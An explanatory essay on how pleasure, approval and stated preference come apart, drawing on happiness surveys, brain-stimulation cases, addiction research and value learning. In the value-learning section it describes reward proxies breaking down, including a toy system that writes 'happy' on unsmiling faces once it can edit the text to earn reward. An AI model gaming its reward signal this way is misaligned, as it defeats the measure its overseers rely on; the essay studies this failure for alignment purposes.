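# How approval, pleasure and stated preference come apart in extreme situations

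## Three signals of what is good for people, and why they usually agree

Nobody can directly measure what is good for a person. Economists, doctors, companies and the designers of AI systems instead rely on signals, or "proxies", which are observable things, such as a rating or a purchase, that stand in for it. They mainly use three. Pleasure is how good an experience feels while it lasts. Approval is a favourable verdict on something that has happened or is happening, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply. A stated preference is what a person says they would choose or want among some options. Economists have generally put less trust in anything people say than in revealed preference, which an observer infers from what a person actually chooses.

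In ordinary life, approval, pleasure and stated preference usually agree, so it rarely matters much which one is used to judge what is good for someone. They can disagree sharply when people have electrodes in the brain, take addictive drugs or use companion chatbots, and in philosophers' thought experiments about machines that supply any experience on demand. Anyone acting on these signals then has to choose which one to follow, and the choice can determine what happens to the person concerned.

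### One holiday, several measurements

A holiday shows how the signals differ. People state a preference when they tell a friend they would rather go to the beach than the mountains, and reveal one when they pay for the beach trip. In both cases they compare options before the holiday, so they have to predict what it will be like. Pleasure is how good or bad each moment of the holiday feels, from a swim to a dull hour at the airport, and involves no comparison. Approval is a judgement of the whole holiday, or whatever the traveller remembers of it. Travellers sometimes express it during the week but more often afterwards, as when they give the hotel five stars. It doesn't require comparing options either, so a traveller can approve of the beach holiday and still think the mountains would have been better.

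In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) took measurements of this kind from 41 students on real spring break holidays. Two weeks before leaving, the students predicted how much they would enjoy themselves. During the trip, a handheld computer prompted them seven times a day to record how they felt at that moment. They rated the trip from memory a few days after coming home and again after four weeks. About a week after that, they answered on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would take the same holiday again.

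The measures mostly agreed. Students who had felt better during the trip remembered it more fondly and were keener to repeat it. The levels differed, though. Forecast and memory were both rosier than the average of the moments, and, oddly, both also contained more negative emotion than the students had reported on the spot. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people leave out the many neutral moments when they look forward or back. When the researchers put the measures into one statistical model, only remembered experience directly predicted the wish to go again. What the students had felt on the beach mattered to that wish through what they remembered of it. (The wish is itself a stated preference. Nobody had to book a second trip.)

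### Why the signals agree

The obvious explanation is that people try things, find out what they enjoy, choose those things again and speak well of them. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes pleasure in biological terms, as a "go" signal that keeps an animal doing something useful, such as eating energy-rich food, and pain as a "stop" signal. These feelings govern only what the animal does in the moment. When the situation recurs, the animal has to rely on a stored evaluation of earlier occasions, which makes the situation attractive or aversive. Choices therefore follow pleasure only to the extent that memory records it accurately.

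They illustrate the point with an imaginary patient who has profound amnesia and two toasters. One toaster gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he remains indifferent between the two. An observer who knew only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

Healthy memory also has gaps. Kahneman and colleagues review a study in which patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and later judged the procedure as a whole. The average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the last moments predicted that judgement well (a correlation of 0.67), while the length of the procedure made almost no difference (0.03), although it varied a great deal. In a second study, of 682 patients,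 doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half of the cases. The extra minute was unpleasant, but for many patients it was less painful than what had come just before. The group that went through it rated the procedure better, even though they had more discomfort in total.

The signals also agree for a less comforting reason. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, argue that expectation, choice and memory are consistent with one another, and that this consistency makes it harder to learn from experience. Someone who believes that beach holidays are relaxing will book one and may well remember it as relaxing afterwards. The spring-break data hint at this, since the students' expectations tended to influence their memories beyond what they had felt during the trip. Where that happens, a forecast, a booking and a five-star review are closer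 to one piece of evidence than to three.

### How closely they agree

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, measured the agreement between what people say they would choose and what they expect to make them happier. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative telephone sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. The surveys drew on 13 hypothetical choices, each between two options. In one of them, a job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for about 7.5 hours of sleep, while another pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only about 6. Respondents said which job would give them a happier life as a whole, and which they thought they would choose. (Other versions asked about satisfaction with life, or about feelings in a typical week.)

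On average the two answers matched 83% of the time, but the rate ranged from well below 50% to above 95%, depending on the scenario and the questionnaire. The team included a choice between an apple and an orange as a check, because they expected no conflict there. Among students who thought the choice of fruit would affect their happiness at all, only 5% gave conflicting answers. When the choice was between following their interests and a more practical career, 38% did, and nearly all of them expected to be happier following their interests but said they would take the practical career.

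In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, choices favored money more than forecasts of happiness did. Of the Denver patients who considered the two jobs, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the higher pay anyway, and 1% did the reverse. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of the students' choices, but sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped to explain them. Only 7% of the students with mismatches called them a mistake, and 23% thought they would regret them. Stated preferences could also differ from each other. When Benjamin and colleagues asked some respondents which option they would *want themselves* to choose, the answer differed in 28% of cases from the choice the respondents had predicted they would make.

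Both answers behind the 83% are forecasts that one person makes from one set of beliefs, so the figure doesn't show whether the $140,000 job would really feel worse. It may also understate the agreement a little. The average gap between the share who would choose an option and the share who expected it to make them happier was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 when separate groups did, which suggests that answering both leads some people to contrast them.

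Benjamin and the same co-authors studied a real choice instead of a hypothetical one in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). They surveyed 561 American medical students shortly after the students had submitted their final rankings of hospital training posts, a decision that shapes a career and that students deliberate over for months. When the team compared posts two at a time, students still often preferred the one they expected to make them happier. One of the researchers told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, that this happens 70% to 80% of the time. But prestige, and how well the post suited the student's partner, counted for more in the choice than in expected happiness, and social life counted for less.

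These studies compare choices with expectations, while *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) compares people's ratings of their current lives with what they did next. It uses roughly 700,000 observations from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia, in which people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health. The lower people rated their home, partner or job, the more likely they were to have left by the following year. In nine of twelve comparisons, which also covered hospital stays, the single rating predicted the outcome better than a set of economic and social variables. This is probably the best evidence that approval and revealed preference agree when decisions have real consequences.

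Revealed preference still has a weakness. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, point out that the act of choosing can itself affect a person's welfare, through guilt, pride or anxiety. A guest who would gladly eat the last slice of cake if the host served it may refuse to take it from the plate, so an observer can infer very little from the refusal about how much the guest would enjoy the cake.

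### What a value learner can infer from signals that agree

A value learner is a system that infers what people value from signals and acts on the inference. Its designers supply training data, which consists of records of situations, each with a signal attached. The system uses this data to fit a reward function, a rule that scores any situation, so that the situations people marked as good score highly. It then looks for actions that lead to high scores, including in situations that nobody has marked. The target, which is what is good for people or what they value, appears in the data only through the signals.

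Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Reward splintering for AI design*. After each interaction with an AI system, the person clicks either "I'm happy with that interaction" or a button for disappointment, and the system's reward depends on the click. Later the system also starts to track whether the person smiled. When it checks the old records, smiles and happy clicks match almost perfectly.

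If clicks and smiles always match in the training data, we cannot tell from the data whether the reward was for the click or for the smile. Let *c* = 1 for a happy click and 0 otherwise, and let *s* = 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise. Consider every reward of the form *R* = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*s*, where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Whenever *c* and *s* are equal, *R* equals *c* for any *w*. Every value of *w* therefore fits the data perfectly, and more records of the same kind would not narrow it down. This does not matter yet, because whatever produces smiles also produces clicks.

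The system then encounters people who smile and leave without filling in the survey, for whom *R* = 1 − *w*. It also encounters bored people who click at random and happen to hit the happy button without smiling, for whom *R* = *w*. The weight *w*, which made no difference before, now determines the reward. If *w* = 1, the system gets a reward of 0 for the smiling people who left and 1 for the bored ones. Armstrong remarks that a smile is a much more reliable sign of happiness than a completed survey, although the designers had rewarded the click.

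Records of real life would be messier than this and would show some disagreement between the signals, but there would be little of it where it was most needed. Benjamin and colleagues found the closest agreement in the choice between an apple and an orange, and they suggest that minor decisions like this may make up most of the decisions in life. The signals conflicted more in choices of career and college, which are much rarer.

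Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases like the smiling people who walk out, where a concept breaks down because features that used to occur together separate in a new situation. He treats "happiness" as a label for a bundle of such features, including a feeling, a smile, some brain chemistry and a tendency to say "I am happy". Concept extrapolation is the response to splintering, and it means extending a concept or goal from the setting where the system learned it to one where its usual features no longer occur together. In the example, the system would have to work out what a happy interaction is when there is a smile and no click.

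People also redefine concepts when circumstances change. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death, which once meant that the heart had stopped. That was easy to check, and the other features of death followed from it. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it, and people redefined death as the loss of brain function. A police AI that still used the old definition would wrongly arrest transplant surgeons.

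Machine-learning systems have already failed in this way on simpler tasks. Franklin and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. They also describe agents that learned to play CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the right end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

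It is hard to list in advance which features might stop occurring together. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes training images that show one handwritten zero above another, or a one above a one. A human sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any of hundreds, down to the upper left curve of a single zero. Only later images, such as a zero above a one, show which of these features can occur separately. There may also be more than one way to extend a concept to new situations. The everyday idea of temperature has been extended into two concepts, a quantity in physics and the sensation of feeling hot or cold.

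For value learning, a situation is "extreme" if it falls outside the range in which the signals were seen to agree. It need not be intense or exotic. For Armstrong's system, a person who smiles and skips the survey is enough. A system that detects the disagreement can ask for more feedback or act cautiously, but the optimiser, meaning whatever is pushing a signal upwards, often creates these situations. Franklin and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Selecting hard for a high proxy selects both for what is good and for any gap between the proxy and what is good. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes a toy system that earns its reward from pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". The words match the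 faces until the system gains the ability to change the text, and then it produces unsmiling faces with "happy" written across them.

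## Brain electrodes: pressing the button without clear pleasure

In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds implanted an electrode in a rat's brain, put the rat in an open field and pressed a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds (2024), this convinced him that he had made a real discovery, and he then let rats work for the current themselves. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats would work for stimulation at several sites deep in the brain.

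Some of Olds's rats pressed a lever for 24 hours without rest, up to 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. Hungry rats often ignored food and kept stimulating themselves. By 1956 Olds was calling the stimulated sites "pleasure centers", on the natural assumption that an animal must enjoy what it works this hard for. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits Olds's 1954 paper with transforming how scientists understood motivation, emotion and reward. Olds later grew less sure about the pleasure. In his last publication, in 1977, he wrote that the question of a common denominator behind the lever-pressing was unanswered and deserved further study.

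### Patient B-19

Unlike rats, people can report how the current feels. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in psychiatric patients in 1950. His program ran for three decades and involved about 100 people, according to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000). The best known is a 24-year-old man whom Heath called B-19. He had epilepsy and depression, took a wide range of drugs and told Heath that he thought about suicide every day. He was gay, and Heath wanted to see whether brain stimulation could make him heterosexual.

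Heath placed electrodes in several regions of B-19's brain and, for limited periods, gave him a push-button device to stimulate them himself. B-19 soon concentrated on the septal region, near the area that Olds and Milner had stimulated in rats. Retellings differ on how often he pressed the button. Gizmodo reports 850 presses in three hours. Heath's 1972 paper, quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, gives counts of 1,200, 1,500 and 900 for three occasions. The session with 1,200 presses lasted three hours, an average of one press every nine seconds. B-19 protested each time the researchers took the device away.

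Heath also wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth towards others and sexual arousal. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) also mentions euphoria, relaxation and confidence, and describes these states as "subjectively reported and behaviorally observed".

The experiment was abusive. B-19 was in police custody when he agreed to it, and Heath was trying to remove a sexual orientation that needed no treatment. Heath hired a prostitute to have sex with B-19 in the laboratory while he recorded B-19's brain activity. According to a review of a book about Heath in The New York Review of Books, two of his early subjects died of brain abscesses after the operation, and his team gave LSD and mescaline to patients with schizophrenia to provoke psychotic symptoms and study them. B-19's circumstances also weaken the evidence,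 since a man in custody who depends on his doctor has reasons to say what the doctor hopes to hear.

### The woman who asked others to limit her access

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensations. Her doctors had implanted it to relieve chronic pain, and she controlled the current herself. Soon after the operation, she noticed that the stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. They were strongest when she left the current on at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength. She became sexually aroused but did not reach orgasm.

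According to the case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, at the worst stage she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get more current. She continued even though strong stimulation had several times triggered episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. In the last two years covered by the report, she also had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, at times drank water compulsively, and did almost nothing else.

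Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case established the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation, the general name for treatment with implanted electrodes.

### "Wanting" without liking

In *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* (2011), the psychologist Kent Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach suspect that neither patient got much pleasure from the current. They note that Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that it felt pleasant, or even exclaiming "Oh – that feels nice!" The stimulation made him want more stimulation and more sex, but it did not produce an orgasm and never served as a substitute for sex. They also note that during a session in the clinic, the woman had erotic sensations with an undercurrent of anxiety and was so thirsty that she drank copiously throughout. They suggest that both electrodes mainly caused "wanting".

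"Wanting", in quotation marks, is a technical term for the brain's motivational pull towards a reward or its cues. It is also called incentive salience, because it makes a thing stand out and seem worth going after. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, distinguishes it from pleasure and from ordinary desire, in which a person has a goal in mind and can say what it is. "Wanting" normally just adds urgency to what someone already desires, but it sometimes occurs without that desire, as when a person who has had enough peanuts notices they have reached for more.

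Different parts of the brain produce "wanting" and pleasure. The "wanting" system is large. At its centre, nerve cells in the midbrain release the chemical messenger dopamine into several regions, including the nucleus accumbens, a structure at the bottom front of the brain. Pleasure depends on a handful of much smaller sites, which *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) calls "hedonic hotspots". Those mapped in rats are each about a cubic millimetre in size. The hotspot in the nucleus accumbens takes up about a tenth of that structure, and as far as anyone knew in 2015, the rest could not increase pleasure.

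Researchers find the hotspots by injecting tiny drops of a drug and watching the rat's face. Rats that taste sugar stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their lips, and a bitter taste makes them gape and shake their heads. Newborn babies and apes make similar faces, so the expressions are a reasonable sign of liking in an animal that can't talk. An opioid drug in the accumbens hotspot at least doubles the number of liking expressions that sugar produces. Dopamine stimulation in the same hotspot makes the rat just as eager to eat but doesn't increase its liking expressions. The hotspots also have to act together, because if researchers block opioid activity in the accumbens hotspot, stimulating the hotspot in a neighbouring structure no longer increases liking, and the reverse is also true.

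Studies of reduced dopamine also indicate that dopamine does not produce pleasure. Rats that have lost about 99% of the relevant dopamine cells still make normal liking faces when they taste sugar. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give sweet tastes normal ratings. In some studies, suppressing dopamine in people who had taken cocaine lowered their ratings of wanting but not their ratings of the drug's pleasure. Roy Wise, who originally proposed that dopamine produces pleasure, had given up the idea by the mid-1990s.

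Berridge began to doubt that the electrodes caused pleasure after a 1991 experiment with Elliot Valenstein. They stimulated the lateral hypothalamus of rats, a classic site for self-stimulation, and the rats ate at least four times as much as usual. But the rats didn't lick their lips more when they tasted something sweet, which counted against one explanation at the time, that the current made food taste better. Although they ate more, they liked the taste less, if anything, and some gaped and shook their heads at pure sugar as though it were bitter.

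This could produce compulsive button-pressing. The "wanting" attaches to whatever is present when the current flows, especially the button and the act of pressing it, so each press makes the next more attractive. Kahneman and colleagues treated pleasure itself as the "go" signal that keeps an animal doing something, but if Berridge and Kringelbach are right, the brain can produce that signal without pleasure.

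### How well the rereading holds up

The rat experiments show that stimulation can increase the motivation to eat without making food more pleasant. Berridge and Kringelbach acknowledge that the stimulation could still produce a pleasure of its own while leaving the taste of sugar unchanged. To rule that out, they have to rely on the human cases, where the evidence is much weaker.

Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure. He never quoted B-19 on this, but that proves little, because doctors routinely paraphrase their patients in case reports. Portenoy and colleagues also called their patient's sensations a "pleasurable response", a phrase that Berridge and Kringelbach leave out when they discuss her case. Her anxiety was worst in the later years of use, so she may well have enjoyed the stimulation at first and continued after the enjoyment faded.

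Another of Heath's patients does seem to have described the feeling. José Delgado, a pioneer of brain implants, writes in *Physical Control of the Mind* about a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator with a built-in counter for 17 weeks. He pressed the septal button most, and explained that it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm he could not reach. His account could support either side, because he used a word for pleasure but described something that sounds a lot like anticipation.

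But Heath was not a neutral observer. He believed that an inability to feel pleasure might be the central problem in schizophrenia, and had spent years looking for ways to supply that pleasure. Valenstein later accused him of working without proper controls and "reading what he wanted into the data". Heath himself concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), which describes two patients, that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

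Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that people may mistake strong "wanting" for pleasure, since both can make the world seem suddenly attractive. That may be true, but it makes their rereading hard to test, because a patient who reports no pleasure counts in its favour while one who reports pleasure doesn't count against it. A proper test would need a measure of pleasure in humans that depends neither on how hard people work for the current nor on how they describe it. Berridge and Kringelbach call for more sophisticated studies of pleasure during stimulation. They also say that some electrodes may cause pleasure, and that future ones could.

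B-19 may have felt some pleasure, but his 1,500 presses are poor evidence that he felt a great deal of it, since "wanting" alone could have kept him pressing.

### Electrodes that change people's moods

Surgeons now implant electrodes mostly to treat Parkinson's disease, and researchers have tried them for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. A computer usually delivers the pulses, and many patients can't adjust them, so they have no button to press compulsively. Patients still report how the current affects them.

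Some of these reports fit "wanting" without liking well. In 2008, Thomas Schlaepfer, a psychiatrist in Bonn, and his colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens of people with severe depression and reported "no 'liking' effects during stimulation". The patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. One noticed no change, but remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and planned to go. He went the day after the operation. Another said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed 12 years earlier.

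In other patients the feelings changed while the current stayed on. A man with Parkinson's disease burst out laughing when doctors stimulated his subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure involved in movement. He was amused at first, but as the laughter went on he found it annoying, then unpleasant, and asked the doctors to stop. If they had asked for his approval only in the first few minutes, they would have misjudged how he felt about the whole episode.

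A 33-year-old German man is harder to fit into Berridge and Kringelbach's account. He had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had already helped. Matthis Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described him in 2012 in a paper with the title *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells the case. After the man's battery needed changing, Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him each time to rate his well-being and his anxiety on a scale up to 10:

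| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which left the man with roughly normal levels of happiness and anxiety. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, arguing that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people need room for their moods to vary. The man gave in, went home at 3 volts, and eventually stopped coming to his check-ups.

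This is much better evidence of pleasure than anything about B-19, because the patient rated his feelings at each setting, described them in his own words and smiled. He made his request a day later at the moderate setting, calmly and with a reason, so it looks like an ordinary desire based on the memory of something pleasant. However, the electrodes were still on at 3 volts and may have influenced the request. His pleasure and stated preference agreed, but the doctors doubted that either was a good guide to what was good for him.

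Schlaepfer and the neurologist Helen Mayberg disagree about whether doctors should aim for pleasure. In 2005 Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano reported improvement in six people with depression that no other treatment had relieved. They stimulated an area at the base of the brain that seems to be overactive in depression. Their first patient felt a sudden calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring, and it vanished when they switched off the current. The lasting benefits came over months, without euphoria. Mayberg says that she removes something painful and leaves patients to build their own lives. She predicts that people with electrodes in the reward system will demand more and more current. Schlaepfer thinks the inability to enjoy anything is the core of depression. He reports that stimulating a major pathway of the reward system has never made his patients manic,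 and that the worst effect of too much current was a tingling like the effect of too much coffee. Trials of stimulation for depression and other psychiatric disorders have had mixed results.

Stimulation can also give someone a preference that they are entirely happy with. A 59-year-old Dutchman, "Mr. B", had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. About six months into the treatment, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and from then on listened to nothing but Johnny Cash. Unlike his old compulsions, this desire did not feel alien or urgent to him, and he never tired of the music. His enjoyment, choices and opinions all agreed, but he lost all interest in the music when the stimulator's batteries ran down. His interest returned when the doctors restored the power.

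### What the two patients felt, did and asked for

B-19 and the woman with the thalamic electrode remain the clearest human cases of compulsive pressing. The mismatch between approval, pleasure and stated preference differed between the two, and the woman's answer also depended on when she was asked.

| Signal | B-19 | The woman with the thalamic electrode |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | During stimulation: Heath reported pleasure and warmth; Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that there was much | Early on: erotic sensations that her doctors called pleasurable. In the clinic: the same, mixed with anxiety and thirst. Last two years: frequent anxiety attacks |
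| Choice | During sessions: 900 to 1,500 presses | At the worst stage: stimulation all day, with attempts to raise the current |
| Stated preference | When researchers took the device away: to keep it | At times while she had it: to have less access. After a short break: to have it back |

B-19's protests are consistent with his pressing, but they add little evidence because "wanting" could have produced both. The woman's requests are more informative. She asked for limits on her access when she had the stimulator and asked for it back when she didn't, so anyone who followed her latest request would have returned it every time.

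## Addictive drugs: choices the chooser disowns

Many people with a drug addiction are in much the same position as the woman with the thalamic electrode. They keep taking the drug even though they sincerely want to stop, so their choices suggest a preference for the drug that they would deny if asked. Far more people take addictive drugs than have electrodes in their brains, so there is much more evidence about how pleasure and choice change over time.

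### How "wanting" grows when liking does not

For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people first take a drug for pleasure and later keep taking it to avoid withdrawal. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) list several things this doesn't explain. People get addicted to nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. People who have completed detoxification also often relapse, sometimes months or years after their last dose.

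In 1993 the two psychologists proposed a different explanation, called incentive sensitisation. When a vulnerable person takes a drug repeatedly, with breaks in between, the brain's dopamine system becomes over-reactive, so the drug releases more dopamine than it did at first. The change persists for months or years after the person stops. Since dopamine produces "wanting" and not pleasure, the person "wants" the drug more and more, whether or not they like it more.

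The "wanting" comes in bursts. The brain learns to associate the drug with whatever accompanies it, and these cues then set off the urge. BBC's *The science of addiction* gives a syringe, a spoon, a party and a street corner as examples. Vividly imagining the drug can also set off the urge, and stress and excitement make it stronger. Craving also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, when they can't smoke, but start to crave a cigarette towards the end.

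People can become addicted to a drug without liking it less. In one study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it remained high and stable. Robinson and Berridge's theory requires only that "wanting" outgrow liking. Many people think it also requires drugs to become less enjoyable, and Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. An addicted drinker may still enjoy every drink, so measuring pleasure alone would not reveal the addiction.

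Rats, at least, can also "want" something unpleasant. Researchers paired stimulation of the amygdala, a brain region that can activate the "wanting" system, with a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two touches, but the stimulated rats kept touching it and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. The closest parallel in people comes from drugs for Parkinson's disease. Some of these drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Other patients take far more L-dopa, another Parkinson's drug, than their doctors prescribe, although they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

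Robinson and Berridge don't claim that all drug use works like this. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4% of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop by themselves in their thirties or forties. Such people may have taken drugs only for pleasure, company or relief from distress, and may never have become strongly sensitised.

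The theory also has critics. Some find fewer dopamine receptors of one type in people with addictions, and conclude that these people's dopamine systems are underactive. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could cause the loss, and that the same people's brains often still react strongly to drug cues. Brain scans of people who are already addicted can't easily show which changes came first. Robinson and Berridge are also defending their own theory, and the best-controlled experiments are on rats.

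### Working for a drug that feels like nothing

In some laboratory studies, people worked for doses of a drug that they said they could not feel. Marian Fischman and Richard Foltin let cocaine users earn injections by pressing one of two buttons. On one day, one button delivered a very low dose of cocaine and the other only saline. According to Robinson and Berridge's account, the dose caused no pleasure or arousal and no detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons were worthless and delivered only saline, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Many insisted to Fischman that they had sampled both buttons equally.

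Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, made five volunteers work much harder. All five had injected heroin in the past. Every 100 presses of a lever made a light flash, and after the thirtieth flash, or 3,000 presses, the volunteer received an injection. Each dose was available once every weekday for a week:

| Injection | Volunteers who kept working for it | What they reported |
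|---|---|---|
| Placebo | None | No drug effect to compare |
| 3.75 mg of morphine | 4 of 5 | No difference from placebo |
| 7.5 and 15 mg | 5 of 5 | Inconsistent effects |
| 30 mg | 5 of 5 | Liking, and recognition of the drug as "dope" |

Robinson and Berridge interpret both studies as showing "wanting" without either pleasure or a conscious desire for the drug. That is plausible, but the volunteers may have felt something too faint for a questionnaire to detect, and the sample was only five people. The mismatch was clearest at the lowest dose. At 30 mg, the volunteers worked for the morphine and said they liked it. *Relationship between oral D-amphetamine self-administration and ratings of subjective effects* similarly notes that people's ratings of drugs generally agree with how much they take, although some studies have found otherwise.

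Even if the volunteers felt a trace of pleasure, asking them would not have revealed it. The cocaine users were also wrong about their own behaviour. They didn't think they had chosen cocaine, so they had no reason to disown the choice.

### Withdrawal, habit and rational choice

Other theories explain the same behaviour differently, and it matters which is right, because they disagree about what an addict's choice reveals.

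Opponent-process theory formalizes the withdrawal explanation. Each dose sets off a pleasant process, followed by an unpleasant one that restores balance. With repetition the unpleasant process gets stronger and lasts longer, until people take the drug mainly to escape it. If so, taking another dose can be a sensible choice for someone already addicted, and it reveals a genuine preference for less suffering. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for this reason, but they doubt that withdrawal is the main problem in addiction, because if it were, relieving the distress would cure it. One study of people who stopped using cocaine found modest, fairly short-lived symptoms and no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days.

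If drug use were a habit, it would reveal very little about preferences. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie wrote in 1935 that he was telling a visitor how eating an apple helped him avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. He had finished the apple and lit a cigarette without noticing. But Guthrie acted out of habit because he wasn't paying attention, and buying illegal drugs takes a lot of attention. People have to find money, locate a seller and negotiate, often in new circumstances each day. Some habit theorists now add an urge that makes the habit feel compulsory, which brings their account closer to incentive sensitisation.

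The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1988 that addiction can be rational. In their model, past use of a drug makes present use more rewarding, and people weigh this effect and the future harm when deciding whether to use it today. An addict can be unhappy and still be choosing the best option available, because stopping would make them even unhappier. On this view, the choice is good evidence of what the person prefers overall.

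Drug users respond to incentives, as the rational account predicts. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster let people work for either morphine or money. When the payment rose to $2 for each completed stretch of work, people worked less for the lowest dose that had kept them working, but no less for the highest dose.

But this doesn't show that the choices are rational. Robinson and Berridge distinguish two kinds of compulsion. In the first, the person contributes nothing to what happens, like Aristotle's man carried off by the wind. Almost nobody thinks addiction is like that. In the second, a strong enough urge acts through the person's choices. Starving people may respond to threats and rewards, and they can refuse food many times, but few could refuse every time. A person recovering from addiction may face the urge whenever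 they encounter a cue, and a single failure can lead to a relapse.

These explanations can be true of different people, or of one person on different days. Incentive sensitisation has the clearest advantage over the others when someone relapses long after withdrawal has ended and doesn't expect to enjoy the drug much. It gives a reason to discount the choice, but only if the person's other wishes count for more than the urge.

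### Willing and unwilling addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of why people might disown their own choices. He distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire to take a drug or to refrain, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be the one that leads to action.

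Frankfurt's unwilling addict has two conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and to refrain. He also has a second-order volition to act on the desire to refrain, but he acts on the desire for the drug. In that sense he does what he wants, though he can reasonably say that this desire moves him against his will. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes freedom of action, roughly the freedom to do what one wants, from freedom of the will, the freedom to will what one wants. The unwilling addict lacks freedom of the will.

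The willing addict has the same craving and is happy to have it. If it began to fade, he would do whatever he could to get it back, as *Frankfurt's Theory* explains. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict's will isn't free either, since the craving would win whether he endorsed it or not, but that he still takes the drug of his own free will. (A third character, the "wanton", also has the craving but doesn't care which of his desires wins.)

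All three could buy the same drug from the same dealer every day, leaving identical purchase records. Only one of them wishes that he would stop. An observer has to find out what they think of their own desires to tell them apart.

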